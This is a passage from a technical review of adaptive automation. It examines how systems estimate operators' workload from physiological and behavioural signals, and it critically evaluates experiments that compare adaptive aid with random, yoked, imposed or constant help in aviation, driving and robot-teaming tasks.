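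In this example, a switch-off threshold of 30% would stop the oscillation, because the average cannot fall below 35% while the images continue. But if a naturally tense operator's estimate never fell below 32%, the aid would stay on for the whole shift. A safer rule also depends on the task, and returns the messages only when no more than one image is waiting.

Lagu, Landry and Yoo (2013), in *Adaptive function allocation stabilization and a comparison of trigger types*, examined whether an adaptive system settles down. They compared heart-rate triggers with performance triggers, and several ways of dividing the work. Adaptation improved performance on the main task by 6% on average but did not improve the secondary task. The heart-rate trigger caused frequent switching. The level of automation had also still not settled after 30 minutes. Lagu and colleagues take this as a sign that adaptation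 stays relevant over longer periods, but it could also mean that the loop was oscillating. Comparing each change of level with the demands at that moment would help distinguish the two explanations.

Lagu's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, found that errors depended on the combination of trigger and adaptation. The heart-rate trigger led to nearly 114% more errors than the other combinations when the system transformed part of the task, but not when it took over the whole task. The remaining combinations did not differ significantly. Partial transformation may have caused more errors because the task changes each time the trigger fires, whereas an operator who has given up the whole task has nothing to relearn until it comes back. Designers therefore have to test the trigger and the adaptation together.

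### Tracing high load to its cause

Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, built an assistant that bases its help on the cause of the workload, because an estimate of 63% does not show which task to take away from the operator. The assistant supports a two-person helicopter crew whose commander also directs several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit.

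The assistant's task model stores eight numbers for every task the crew can do, describing the task's demands on seeing, hearing, thinking, speaking and using the hands. Software infers what each pilot is doing from button presses, control movements, gaze and speech. It then adds up the demands of the current tasks, with a penalty for tasks that compete for the same resource, as in Wickens's theory. Because it also has the mission plan, it can run the same calculation for the next few minutes and predict a workload peak.

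The assistant can intervene in response to a predicted workload peak, a planned task that nobody has done in time, or a sudden change such as a system failure. It first checks whether the crew is already dealing with the problem. If they aren't but have spare capacity, it shows a message and highlights the problem on the display. If one more task would overload them, it simplifies the situation, for example by offering a solution that the pilot can accept with one button. It does the task itself only if the crew cannot cope and the risk is high. It then announces this aloud and adds the task to a list on the display.

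In one simulated mission, a heavily loaded helicopter took off as enemy troops approached. The pilot was flying the take-off and checking the helicopter's position on the map, and had not finished the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the defences against enemy sensors and weapons. The assistant completed the checklist. A system that detected only a high heart rate could not have identified the checklist as the task to take over.

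Trained military helicopter pilots flew the missions in a simulator and then discussed 45 interventions in detail. They found 87% of the interventions useful and the type of intervention suitable in 93%. The timing suited them and they clearly understood which type of help they were getting in 78% of cases each. The assistant took away too much work in 11% of cases and too little in 14%. Brand and Schulte also report that the assistant prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear at the last moment.

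The pilots were rating help they had already received, and nobody flew comparison missions without the assistant. Lowering forgotten landing gear is still a convincing case, because the benefit is obvious and doing it needlessly does little harm. The ratings are weaker evidence for the less dramatic interventions, where the crew might have recovered without help.

The model's main limitation is that it stores only one set of demands for each task. A trainee and a veteran flying the same take-off would get the same total, even though Brand and Schulte's definition of workload also includes departures from a pilot's usual behaviour. Building such a model for a new job also takes a lot of expert work.

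In *An adaptive supervisory-based human-robot teaming architecture*, Heard (2019) uses measurements of the person to identify the cause of high workload. An algorithm estimates overall workload and five components: cognitive, auditory, visual, speech and physical. The system then adapts to reduce the component that is high. If the supervisor of the four aircraft had a high visual load, the system could speak the fault messages. If the supervisor were on the phone, it could show them as text. Heard developed the algorithm on data from two experiments, one with people working beside a robot and one with people supervising. A pilot study found that the adaptive system could improve task performance. This is encouraging, but a pilot study cannot show whether targeting a component works better than reducing load generally.

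### Waiting for a lapse

RASMUS, a diagnostic system from the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, is based on the view that higher effort is often a healthy response. An operator who works harder when more images arrive is adapting successfully, and a machine that steps in then would interfere. RASMUS therefore checks for a reason to help only after performance has slipped, for instance when a task has passed its time limit.

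The software's developers tried it on a simulated naval task in which people identify, warn and engage aircraft. After a lapse, the software checks for three states: high workload, fatigue from monotony, and attention on the wrong task. It diagnoses high workload if at least three of these five indicators are critical: heart-rate variability, breathing rate, pupil size, mouse clicks and the number of open tasks. A bodily measure counts as critical when its 30-second average is more than one standard deviation from the person's baseline.

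The majority vote protects against errors in a single sensor. If each of the five indicators were critical by chance 16% of the time, independently of the others, at least three would be critical together only about 3% of the time. The real protection is smaller because the indicators are not independent. For example, people click more when they have more tasks open.

A second component, the adaptation manager, chooses the help. When workload is high, it automatically identifies low-priority aircraft to reduce the operator's work. If the operator is attending to the wrong task, an arrow attached to the mouse pointer shows where the most urgent one is. A tired operator may not see an arrow, so the manager sounds an alarm instead. It also checks whether the help can work, because automating tasks does nothing for an inexperienced operator who is struggling with just one.

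When workload falls, the manager stops identifying new aircraft but keeps the identifications it has already made, marked with a badge until the operator confirms them. Resetting them to "unknown" would give the operator a lot of work at once and could trigger the aid again.

In a German dissertation on the adaptation manager, *Dynamische Adaptierung der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion auf der Basis mentaler Zustände*, Fuchs (2023) first tested five kinds of help one at a time with 24 people. None significantly improved performance. Visual cues shortened the periods of high workload. Removing clutter from the display shortened the periods of misplaced attention but made them more frequent. With automation, people tended to take longer on a laborious data-entry task that was not automated, perhaps because they were busy confirming the system's identifications.

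The experiment may have hidden some benefits of the help. Participants knew which period came without it, and some said they would have to try especially hard then. Fuchs also excluded tasks that were still open when a period ended, which removed some of the worst performances from the comparison.

In the second experiment, the manager chose among all five kinds of help. Sixteen Fraunhofer employees who had never done the task worked through one scenario with the manager and one without any help. With the manager, they completed 17% more tasks correctly, had 24% fewer lapses, and had shorter periods of critically high workload. Because the comparison scenario had no help, these gains may come from having the aids rather than from how the manager chose and timed them. Giving another group the same aids on a schedule unrelated to its state would separate these explanations.

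A system that waits for a lapse before acting cannot prevent the first one. Waiting is reasonable for a fault message that can be handled a minute later, since it leaves a coping operator alone, but not when the operator might forget to lower the landing gear.

### Leaving the decision to the crew

A system can also estimate workload and leave the response to people. Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues (2017) tested one such system, the Crew Workload Manager, in *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback*. It shows two pilots whether each of them has a low, medium or high workload, with a five-minute history. When one pilot's workload is high and the other's is low, a message points out the imbalance, and the pilots decide whether to move a task. Pilots may be reluctant to admit that they are overloaded, or too busy to notice that a colleague is, so the display is meant to act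 as an "honest broker".

Six men each worked with a partner on five flight-like tasks, not knowing that the partner belonged to the research team. The pair could transfer only the radio task between them. Each 15-minute trial had four scored periods in which the workload became unbalanced. If the participant did nothing for 60 seconds, the partner offered or asked for help.

| Average per trial | Without the display | With the display |
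|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced time, first division of tasks | 190 s | 125 s |
| Unbalanced time, second division of tasks | 212 s | 161 s |
| Correct requests to share | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Mistaken requests to share | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The fall in unbalanced time and the rise in correct requests were significant, but the rise in mistaken requests was not. Performance on the five tasks did not change. Dorneich and colleagues had not expected an immediate improvement, and they regard the result as evidence that watching the display does not harm the pilots' performance. With six people, the experiment could have missed a modest decline.

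The display showed the workload level that the researchers had set through the pace of the tasks, not a measurement of the pilots' workload, so it was as accurate as those settings. This was a sensible way to test the display on its own, but a real classifier would sometimes show a calm pilot as overloaded. Dorneich and colleagues leave open how accurate the estimates must be for pilots to keep trusting them. The trials without the display always came first, so practice may explain part of the gain, despite long training beforehand.

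The supervisor of the four aircraft has no colleague to take over a task, so a similar display could only suggest handing one to the system. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* notes that an operator's or a colleague's perception of the operator's workload can also trigger an adaptation. Li, Sarter and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation*, argue from operational experience that neither adaptive nor adaptable automation is enough alone. They propose that the operator and system choose and start the automation together. Based on the decision rule, the system could make minor, reversible changes by itself and ask before major ones, provided that answering takes less effort than the aid saves.

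### Planning several steps ahead

The rule C / (B + C) assumes the system decides only once, but in practice it can wait for more evidence. Suppose waiting for another independent estimate lowers the benefit of aid from 3 to 2, because some of the harm has happened by then. After one alarm, when the probability of overload is 23%, acting at once has an expected gain of −0.08. If the system waits and acts only on a second alarm, the probability that it helps an overloaded operator is 0.23 × 0.85 = 0.195, and the probability that it disturbs one who is coping is 0.77 × 0.15 = 0.116. The expected gain is 0.195 × 2 − 0.116 × 1, or about 0.27, so waiting is better. After two alarms, when the probability of overload is 63%, the expected gain is about 1.5 from acting at once and only about 1.0 from waiting for a third, so the system should act.

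A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) extends this calculation over many steps. "Partially observable" means that the system sees only signals that depend on workload, never the workload itself. The designer specifies how each action changes the chance that the operator will be overloaded next, how likely each signal is in each state, and the value of each outcome. After every action and signal, the system updates its probability that the operator is overloaded and follows the plan with the highest expected total value.

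A planner of this kind can handle aid that switches itself off, because it accounts for the aid's calming effect on the operator. Suppose the probability of overload is 63%, the system has taken over the fault messages, and the next estimate raises no alarm. Under the usual assumption that an overloaded operator sets off an alarm 85% of the time, the probability falls to 23%, below the 25% limit, and the system returns the messages. But while the system handles the messages, an operator who would be overloaded without help might set off an alarm only 30% of the time. The odds then change by a factor of 0.70 / 0.85, and the probability that the operator still needs the aid falls only to 58%.

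The planner is only as good as these numbers, which someone has to measure both with the aid on and with it off. *Reinforcement learning* avoids specifying them all in advance. The system tries actions, receives scores for them, and gradually favours those that score well.

Training a policy by trial and error creates three problems when human operators are involved. Learning can take thousands of attempts, while a typical experiment has a few dozen people. Developers can train the policy on a simulated operator instead, but it will then learn the simulation's errors. Trial and error also means deliberately giving some people help at the wrong moment, which is acceptable for the timing of a status report but not for the approval of targets. Finally, the score used in training may reward the wrong behavior. If it rises whenever estimated workload falls, the policy can score best by taking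 over every task, which leaves the operator calm but unaware of problems such as a fuel leak in one aircraft. The score therefore has to include how well the operator copes after the work is handed back.

Brand and Schulte's assistant and the Fraunhofer manager both follow rules that their designers wrote rather than learning a policy in this way, so one can check afterwards why an aid started.

### Acting without naming the state

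Vogl uses the six layers between sensing and action to limit what a system may do when its evidence is weak. Designers set requirements for each layer before deployment, and the system checks during operation whether the current data still meet them.

| Layer | Requirement | Possible response if the data fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The sensors cover what the forecast needs | Use a smaller set of sensors that developers have tested separately |
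| Signal quality | The readings are reliable enough | Give damaged readings less weight or drop them |
| Baseline and context | The reference values suit this person, task and moment | Limit the conclusions that rest on them |
| State | The signals can separate the possible states, such as fatigue and overload | Leave the state unnamed and forecast from the readings |
| Forecast | Past forecasts matched later events and came early enough to help | Switch to a fallback that the designers chose beforehand |
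| Policy | The action does more good than harm and lies within the system's authority | Do nothing, or gather more evidence |

Vogl illustrates the layers with an invented case in which a pilot flies an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. The system forecasts whether the aircraft will stray too far sideways in the 30 seconds around the point where it picks up the runway's guidance beam. Head movement spoils the EEG, so the system drops it and uses the other sensors, a combination that developers have already tested. The pilot's physiological signals are slightly raised, as expected during an approach, and the forecast risk is low, so the system does nothing.

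Then the pilot's gaze narrows to a small part of the display, radio replies slow down and the aircraft begins to drift. The system still cannot tell fatigue from overload using these signals, so it does not label the pilot's state. It can still forecast the risk, because developers have tested a method that predicts risk directly from the readings, and the risk is now above the limit. The system postpones a routine reminder until the aircraft has picked up the beam. It does not take over the flight controls, because a forecast of danger is not evidence that taking control would help.

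The remedy in this example works whether the pilot is tired or overloaded, so the system does not need to identify which. Taking over the fault messages suits an overloaded supervisor but not a drowsy one. A system that cannot distinguish the two states should prefer an action that is safe in both, such as holding back a routine report or highlighting the most urgent aircraft.

Vogl also distinguishes a low forecast from a missing one. If the eye tracker fails, the absence of a warning does not mean that the operator is coping, so the system should announce that its monitoring has become less reliable or switch to its fallback. Vogl further warns that if the system keeps adjusting its baseline to a tiring operator during a shift, it will come to treat fatigue as normal.

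Strict requirements can leave the system inactive much of the time. If each of the first five layers met its requirements 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would do so at once only 59% of the time. Skipping the state layer would raise this to 66%. The fallback would therefore run for at least a third of the shift, and it would need as much testing as the main system. Vogl leaves the requirements to the developers of each application, so two teams could follow the proposal and build systems that differ greatly in how cautiously they act.

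Nobody has yet tested the full chain. Vogl suggests comparing two systems with the same sensors, forecasting model and aids, only one of which applies the layered checks. Researchers would deliberately remove sensors, contaminate signals and use unsuitable baselines, then count unjustified interventions and missed chances to help. Vogl writes that the extra complexity is not justified if the checks improve neither decisions nor the team's results.

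## Do teams perform better when the system adapts?

In most closed-loop experiments, people performed better with a system that adapted to their state than with no help. These results don't show whether the estimate of their state mattered, because taking work away from a busy person tends to help regardless of how the timing is chosen. The most informative experiments therefore also gave some people the same amount of help at times unrelated to their state.

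### Which comparison shows what

Suppose the supervisor of the four aircraft misses ten fault messages an hour. A system that tracks the supervisor's pupils takes over the messages during busy spells, about 40% of the time, and the misses fall to three an hour. The table adds other conditions to separate the sources of that gain. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Missed messages per hour | What the comparison shows |
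|---|---|---|
| No aid | 10 | The starting point |
| Aid during a random 40% of the time | 6 | Having less work removes four misses |
| Aid for 40% of the time, when the pupils indicate overload | 3 | Good timing removes three more |
| Aid for 40% of the time, when at least two images are waiting | 3 | A count of images times the aid equally well |
| Aid always on | 0 | Constant aid is best while it works |

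In this example the pupil data are useful, but the console data already contain the same information, so the eye tracker adds nothing. The last row needs a further test in which the aid stops without warning, because constant automation causes the out-of-the-loop problem.

Researchers can give a comparison group as much help as the adaptive group in two ways. A random schedule turns the aid on as often and for as long as the adaptive system did, but at times chosen by chance. In a yoked control, each comparison participant gets the exact schedule that the state of a partner in the adaptive group produced. The two can give different results. If everyone sees the same radar images at the same time, the partner's schedule will often provide help when the yoked operator is busy too, so any remaining advantage of the adaptive group comes from responding to the individual rather than to the task.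 Badly timed help can also harm the comparison group's performance, which makes the adaptive system look better than it is unless some participants work without aid.

Separating the effect of when help is given from the effect of how much is given takes more participants than most laboratories recruit. Researchers need about 16 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between them. If half of that difference comes from the amount of help and half from its timing, they need about 63 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the timing effect alone.

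### Does the timing of help matter?

NASA's early work on this question used the beta-based EEG ratio as its index of engagement. In 1995, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome built a negative-feedback loop around this index. The computer took over part of the work when the index rose and gave it back when the index fell. Under positive feedback, the computer does the reverse, giving people more work when the index is already high.

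Pope and colleagues used the two feedback rules to choose between several candidate indices. They reasoned that, under negative feedback, manual work should raise a good index and trigger the automation, which should then lower the index and bring back manual work. With a good index, the system should therefore switch more often under negative feedback than under positive feedback. The beta ratio showed the clearest contrast. The study tested the indices and did not show that switching helped anyone. Its test also favoured rapid switching, which designers of operator aids now try to prevent.

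*A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (Prinzel, 1998), a doctoral dissertation, tested whether the switching helped. Thirty-six people used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while counting rare high tones among low ones. For 12 of them, their own EEG switched the steering between manual and automatic. Another 12 received the first group's switching schedules, and the last 12 received a random schedule with a similar number of switches. Everyone did 16 minutes under each of the two feedback rules or its matching schedule, and the table gives averages over both.

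| Group | Tracking error | Workload rating (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|
| Own EEG | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Yoked | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random | 10.45 | 88.5 |

The people whose own EEG drove the switching had 23% less tracking error than the yoked group and 18% less than the random group. Their advantage came from the negative-feedback run. If the yoked and random groups rated their workload about the same in both runs, as Prinzel's tests suggest, the adaptive group must have rated its workload at about 41 under negative feedback and about 86 under positive feedback. That is a very large effect for a change in timing, and the experiment is worth repeating with more people.

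Two other measures, neither of which controlled the switching, support the same conclusion. The adaptive group scored about 94 for counting the tones under negative feedback, compared with 83 to 87 in every other combination of group and rule. Their P300 response to the tones, a brain wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds after an unexpected event and shrinks when another task takes up attention, averaged 4.4 under negative feedback, compared with 1.75 to 2.2 in the other combinations. Both results suggest that people in the adaptive group had attention to spare under negative feedback.

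The evidence is still weaker than it looks. The overall difference in tracking error between the three groups was barely significant, with a test value of 3.31 against a threshold of about 3.28, although the combined effect of group and rule was clearer. No group steered by hand throughout, so the experiment cannot show that the adaptive group did better than it would have without automation. Badly timed switches may have hurt the other two groups.

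Part of the tracking advantage could also come from which moments were scored. Under negative feedback, people steered when the index was low and the computer steered when it was high. If people steer worse when the index is high, and the tracking score covers only manual steering, the rule removed their worst moments from the score. Having the computer steer at those moments may be a real benefit if it steers well then, but that is different from making the person steer better. The tone-counting results don't have this problem because people counted tones the whole time.

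The practical obstacle is frequent switching. Under negative feedback, the adaptive group had about 69 switches in 16 minutes, or one every 14 seconds. The index covered the latest 20 seconds, so a typical estimate mixed data from before and after a switch. Someone can cope with this when the task is one circle on a screen, but the supervisor of the four aircraft would spend much of the shift working out who was handling what.

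In 2007, Wilson and Russell tested adaptive aid with ten operators who supervised four simulated aircraft. A neural network estimated each operator's workload from body signals, and when it detected high workload, the system provided aid that eased the targeting work. For each operator, the researchers chose the difficulty level at which this happened. Successful weapon releases rose from 30% without aid to 80% with it. Aid helped less when the difficulty level was based on the group's average.

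Aid given at random helped less than aid based on the operator's state, and it harmed the best operators, who presumably needed it least. This is the strongest evidence that timing matters in a realistic supervisory task, because the experiment included both no aid and random aid. The comparison with no aid shows that adaptive aid improved on working alone and did not merely avoid the harm that random aid caused.

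The network was right 95.7% of the time on held-out data but 83.6% of the time in a new run, so its error rate nearly quadrupled. Task performance still improved greatly. An estimate that is wrong one time in six can be good enough if needless aid does little harm, as the decision rule C / (B + C) would predict.

Another of their results suggests that continuous monitoring may be less necessary. In one condition, the aid stayed on until the subtask ended, even if estimated workload fell sooner. This was not significantly worse than switching the aid off as soon as workload dropped, though with only ten operators the study could have missed a moderate difference. If the result holds, the system needs the estimate only to start the aid, and can stop it when the console records the end of the subtask. That would also prevent most of the repeated switching on and off.

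In the air traffic control experiment by Aricò and colleagues, the aid simplified the radar screen. It came on mostly in the demanding periods, so the trigger was well timed, and the students' workload fell when it was on. The fall in workload is weaker evidence for the EEG index, because a simpler screen should lower workload whatever triggers the change. A useful comparison would be the same simplification triggered by the number of aircraft in the sector.

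### When the estimate also chooses the people

A fair comparison requires randomly assigning people to each kind of aid. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human-robot teaming with a closed-loop system* (Teo, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2018) did not do this. Sixty-two students supervised a simulated ground robot. They identified changes to icons on a map and, in some periods, also looked for threatening figures in a video. The index built from each person's own markers estimated their workload. After three high readings in a row, the robot announced that it would help, and from then on a beep sounded at every change on the map.

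Anyone whose index had not triggered the aid after ten minutes got it anyway for the last five. The researchers called this *imposed aid* and compared it with adaptive aid. The table shows the scenario that included both tasks. "Without aid" refers to an earlier five-minute run.

| Measure | Adaptive aid (15 people) | Imposed aid (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Map changes correctly identified, without aid | 38.8% | 43.7% |
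| Map changes correctly identified, with aid | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| Response time, without and with aid | 1.68 s, 1.52 s | 1.57 s, 1.53 s |
| Changes given the wrong label, without and with aid | 7.4%, 11.9% | 7.8%, 12.6% |
| Threats found, without and with aid | 16.1, 14.4 | 15.9, 15.4 |

The adaptive group improved by 17 percentage points and the imposed group by 8.5, and Teo and colleagues conclude that adaptive aid was largely superior. However, the adaptive group started almost five points lower, which accounts for more than half of its extra improvement. With the aid, the groups differed by less than four points, about the difference expected from chance in samples this size.

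People who trigger a workload alarm are likely to be struggling, and people who struggle with a task have more room to improve with any help. The imposed group also got its aid later, after at least ten minutes of work. A better design would run the index for everyone and, when someone crosses the limit, randomly assign them to get help immediately or five minutes later. Both groups would then contain the same kind of people.

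The index also missed many people who needed help. Of the 62 people, 43 never triggered the aid in either scenario, yet the second task cut their correct identifications from about 65% to 44%, a drop that a performance measure would have detected. The aid was triggered by 15 people (24%) in the scenario with both tasks and by 10 (16%) in the scenario with only the map task, where it should have stayed off. The index therefore barely distinguished the two scenarios, although it had little time to respond because the second task began only five minutes before the cut-off.

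The beep also had drawbacks. Everyone found slightly fewer threats in the video when it was on, perhaps because it drew their attention back to the map, and more map changes were mislabeled. In the map-only scenario, false alarms rose from 0.9 to 1.6 per person in the adaptive group and fell from 0.9 to 0.5 in the imposed group. The imposed group's workload index also rose slightly when the beeps began. An aid that raises the measure that triggers it can never switch itself off, although that did not matter here because the robot never withdrew its help.

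### Would constant help do as well?

In some tasks, the obvious alternative to an adaptive system is one that helps all the time. The driving experiment by Cabrall and colleagues shows why this alternative is easy to overlook. Thirty-one people steered a simulated car along an empty road at a fixed 70 km/h, and a beep signaled them six times to change a CD in a player beside the wheel. In the *backup* condition, the automation took over the steering when the driver looked away for 1.5 seconds. In the *forced* condition, looking away for that long returned the steering to the driver. The figures below are medians, except in the first row.

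| Measure | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the drive with automatic steering | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from the lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Same, counting only manual steering | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from the lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating | 47% | 32% | 47% |

The two adaptive conditions had opposite effects, although they used the same eye tracker and 1.5-second threshold and estimated distraction equally well. In the forced condition, at least half of the drivers were at some point more than 2.5 m from the center of the 5 m lane, which put the middle of the car past the lane's edge. Handing the wheel to someone who is busy with a CD is a bad response to distraction. It did not even bring drivers' eyes back to the road, since they looked away slightly more than in manual driving.

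The simulator made the handover harder than necessary. While the car steered itself, the driver's wheel was disconnected, so the car could jerk to a new angle when control returned to the driver. A wheel that turned with the automated steering might have reduced the largest errors.

Backup automation beat manual driving on every measure, and 22 of the 31 drivers liked it best. But the automation steered perfectly, so lane position was bound to improve whenever it was on, and leaving it on for the whole drive would have reduced the error to zero. The reason not to leave it on is that real automation fails and drivers lose practice, but this experiment had no failures. Drivers also looked away from the road more with the backup than without it. Their trust was justified here, but looking away would be dangerous with automation that sometimes misses a lane marking.

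A simpler trigger could also have rivalled the eye tracker. The CD tasks began with a beep, and it took about ten seconds after the beep for 90% of drivers to have the automation on. A system connected to the CD player would have detected the task sooner. Gaze is more useful for distractions that the car cannot otherwise detect, such as a phone in the driver's lap. The eye tracker also caused some false switches, probably because the software counted each time it lost track of the eyes as a look away from the road.

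The question of constant help matters most for the experiment by Aygun and colleagues, which tested the pupil algorithm in a team of two people and two robots. The team had to repair power tubes that kept failing in a simulated space station. For each repair, a person switched the tube off from a hallway, a robot mended it, and a person switched it on again. Meanwhile, a rover on Mars reported the positions of rocks by voice, and the people had to mark them on a map, which the robots could not help with.

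Ordinary robots patrolled the station's three wings and reported which wing had a damaged tube, but not which tube it was. For 30 seconds after either person's workload crossed the limit, an adaptive robot that found a damaged tube gave the tube's number, waited beside it and reminded the people that it was ready. While waiting, it could not find damage in other wings. Each pair did one ten-minute run with adaptive robots and one with ordinary robots, with the order varied between pairs. Each run had 24 damaged tubes and 45 rocks.

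| Average per run | Ordinary robots | Adaptive robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.46 | 8.54 |
| Tubes broken for good | 12.23 | 9.23 |
| Final health of the station | 37.08 | 47.92 |
| Rocks marked correctly | 16.62 | 20.23 |
| Rocks missed | 28.00 | 24.08 |

The first three differences are statistically significant. Repairs nearly doubled, a large gain from changing what the robots did and said. Practice does not explain the gain. Pairs repaired about three more tubes in their second run, whichever kind of robot they had, but the published averages fit the statistical model only if about eight of the 13 pairs worked with the adaptive robots first. Practice therefore probably reduced the measured gain. After adjusting for order, the estimated gain is 4.7 tubes rather than the 4.1 in the table.

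The human-only map task is a better test of whether the adaptation relieved people, because the robots could affect it only by leaving people more attention for it. People did slightly better in the adaptive runs, correctly marking between three and four more rocks, but the difference was not significant. The results also include no comparison of workload between the two runs. The repairs may therefore have improved because the robots coordinated better, even if people's workload did not fall.

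The adaptive robots differed from the ordinary ones in two ways. They waited beside a tube, which reduced their patrolling, and they gave the tube's number. The ordinary robots could have given the number all the time without patrolling less. In the ordinary runs, some people never found out which tubes were damaged. Much of the gain could therefore come from information that a well-designed robot would always provide, with no need for an eye tracker.

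The robots were also in adaptive mode 80% of the time, which is close to always. Nobody tested permanent adaptive behaviour. Aygun and colleagues argue that it would have made the team worse, because robots that never resumed their patrol would leave damage in other wings undiscovered. This is plausible, since a robot whose reminder went unanswered would stay at one tube for as long as the workload reading remained high, and two robots could get stuck this way at once. A robot that always named the tube and waited for at most 30 seconds would avoid the problem without measuring pupils. The study also didn't test turning adaptive mode on at random for 80% of the time, although the same software could easily do this with a random or recorded estimate in place of the real one.

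The size of the gain also depends on which pairs are counted. Of 24 pairs, the researchers lost eight to faults in the robots or headsets and excluded the three whose readings never triggered the adaptive mode. Excluding those three is reasonable for measuring the effect of the robots' helpful behaviour, since each pair's two runs were identical by design. But an estimate of the benefit of installing the system has to include teams for whom the adaptive mode never comes on. If the three pairs had gained nothing, the average over 16 pairs would be about 3.3 extra repairs instead of 4.1.

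### When a weak estimate still appears to work

A condition with random estimates would also show whether a classifier contributed anything. It would have been useful in Szczepaniak and colleagues' virtual-reality game for cognitive training, because the classifier was barely better than guessing in live use.

After each level, either the classifier or the player rated the difficulty, and the game changed the interval between cubes, which started at 2.6 seconds. "Too easy" shortened the interval by 0.3 seconds, "too difficult" lengthened it by 0.3 seconds, and "just right" shortened it by 0.1 seconds so that the difficulty kept changing. Fifty-one people each played eight levels in each of four conditions, with either the classifier or the player rating the difficulty, and with or without mental arithmetic.

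When people played only the cube game, both methods ended at about the same difficulty. When they also did the sums, the classifier set a harder game than the players chose for themselves, but they neither performed worse nor reported more frustration. Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that people underestimate their own capacity under load and that the model estimated it more objectively.

The first half of that conclusion has some support, since players tended to call the task too difficult even when they were doing as well as they could. The second half does not follow, because the rule itself pushes the difficulty up even if the classifier uses no information about the player. A classifier that chose equally at random among the three answers would shorten the interval by an average of (0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.03 seconds, per judgement, and by about 0.23 seconds over seven judgements.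 One that always answered "just right" would shorten it by 0.7 seconds over seven judgements.

Doing sums adds mental load, so a classifier that measured load should have made the cube game easier when the sums began. People chose an easier game than the classifier did. The same pattern would appear if the classifier had learned only from the cube game and responded mainly to the movements it involves. Replacing the classifier's judgements with random ones would show how much of the result came from the rule, and would take only another ten minutes of each player's time.

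The game was designed for training, where a harder task may be desirable. Operators instead need to keep some capacity in reserve. A system that kept giving the supervisor of the four aircraft more work because results remained good would remove the reserve needed when three radar images arrive at once.

### How often do researchers run these controls?

Strong comparisons were rare among the 27 closed-loop systems in Kulkarni and Kuber's 2026 review. Ten studies had no control condition and compared people only with themselves before and after. The other 17 had some control, but only seven used a placebo or kept participants unaware of their condition. The typical study had 20 participants, with a range of 3 to 173.

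Few of the systems resemble a human-autonomy team. The most common response, used in eight studies, was neurofeedback, which shows people their own brain activity so that they can learn to change it. Five systems changed the difficulty of a task. Only three (11%) adjusted automation, with 32 participants in total. One used EEG to change how a robot worked with 17 people, another adapted an elbow exoskeleton to fatigue in five people, and the third used the brain activity of ten passengers to alter the driving of a simulated autonomous car.

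Only one of the 27 studies used eye tracking to detect a person's state, despite long-running research on pupils and gaze. It combined gaze with EEG and heart signals in an augmented-reality classroom with 173 participants and reported a 27% reduction in cognitive load. Its 89.3% accuracy measures how well the software distinguished four disorders, not how well it estimated workload.

These shares probably understate the work on operators. Kulkarni and Kuber searched titles, abstracts and keywords for particular words, and they acknowledge that a broader search might have found more. Their list includes none of the experiments described above that compared adaptive aid with yoked, random or imposed aid. But those experiments are also few and mostly small.

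The review's two most informative placebo tests are discouraging. In one, all 24 participants received fake neurofeedback and still improved, which the researchers attributed to an attractive design and an illusion of success. In the other, a yoked group received the same changes in difficulty as the people whose EEG controlled those changes, and improved to a similar degree, so varying the task from time to time may have been enough to help.

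Neurofeedback is prone to placebo effects, so the first result is weak evidence about an aid that takes over fault messages. Such an aid removes work whether or not the operator believes in it. The yoked result is more relevant to operators, and it conflicts with Prinzel's. Both experiments gave the comparison group a schedule produced by another person's brain activity, but only one found that matching the schedule to a person's own state mattered. The tasks, aids and group sizes all differed, and any of these differences may explain the conflict.

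Adaptation can also have drawbacks that performance scores don't measure. In a study of an adaptive video game with 16 players, changing the difficulty according to measured workload did not improve the players' experience, and they reported more negative feelings. Kulkarni and Kuber suggest that the system failed to detect the frustration that repeated changes caused. Most of the systems they reviewed had only two settings, and they suspect that such crude switching may disrupt people more than it helps.

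Twenty of the 27 systems ran only in a laboratory, five in a simulated environment and two in a clinic. None ran with operators doing their ordinary jobs.

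## Where is operator monitoring used outside the laboratory, and under what rules?

Cameras that monitor drivers' eyes are common outside the laboratory because every new car and van in the European Union must warn distracted drivers. These systems check for averted eyes and closed lids, which are much easier to detect than workload. In aircraft and factories, most monitoring is still done for research.

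### Recordings made in flight

Researchers have recorded pilots' brain activity in flight since the late 1950s, despite vibration, wind, noise and the pilots' own movements, according to the 2020 review *Electro-Encephalography and Electro-Oculography in Aeronautics*. One team used a single EEG channel to detect low vigilance on long-haul flights. But *Real-Time Cognitive State Monitoring via Physiological Signals in Commercial Aviation* (2026), a review of 28 publications, concludes that operational aviation still makes little use of such monitoring and calls for long-term trials in real cockpits.

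Taheri Gorji, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Using machine learning methods and EEG to discriminate aircraft pilot cognitive workload*, recorded EEG from ten aviation students in single-engine aircraft, with a safety pilot in the front and a research assistant in the back. Each student wore 20 electrodes for about 1.3 hours. The researchers classed taxiing and level flight as low workload, routine turns and the top of the climb as medium, and steep turns and abandoned landings as high. To check these labels, 24 instructors and managers rated the manoeuvres. Software then estimated the workload level from two minutes of EEG per manoeuvre.

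The best version was right 91.7% of the time, against 33% by chance. A second version, which differed only in how it picked 15 of the 228 features, was right 68.3% of the time. These percentages match 55 and 41 correct answers out of 60, the number of recordings that ten pilots and six manoeuvres would give. If so, the two results differ by only 14 recordings.

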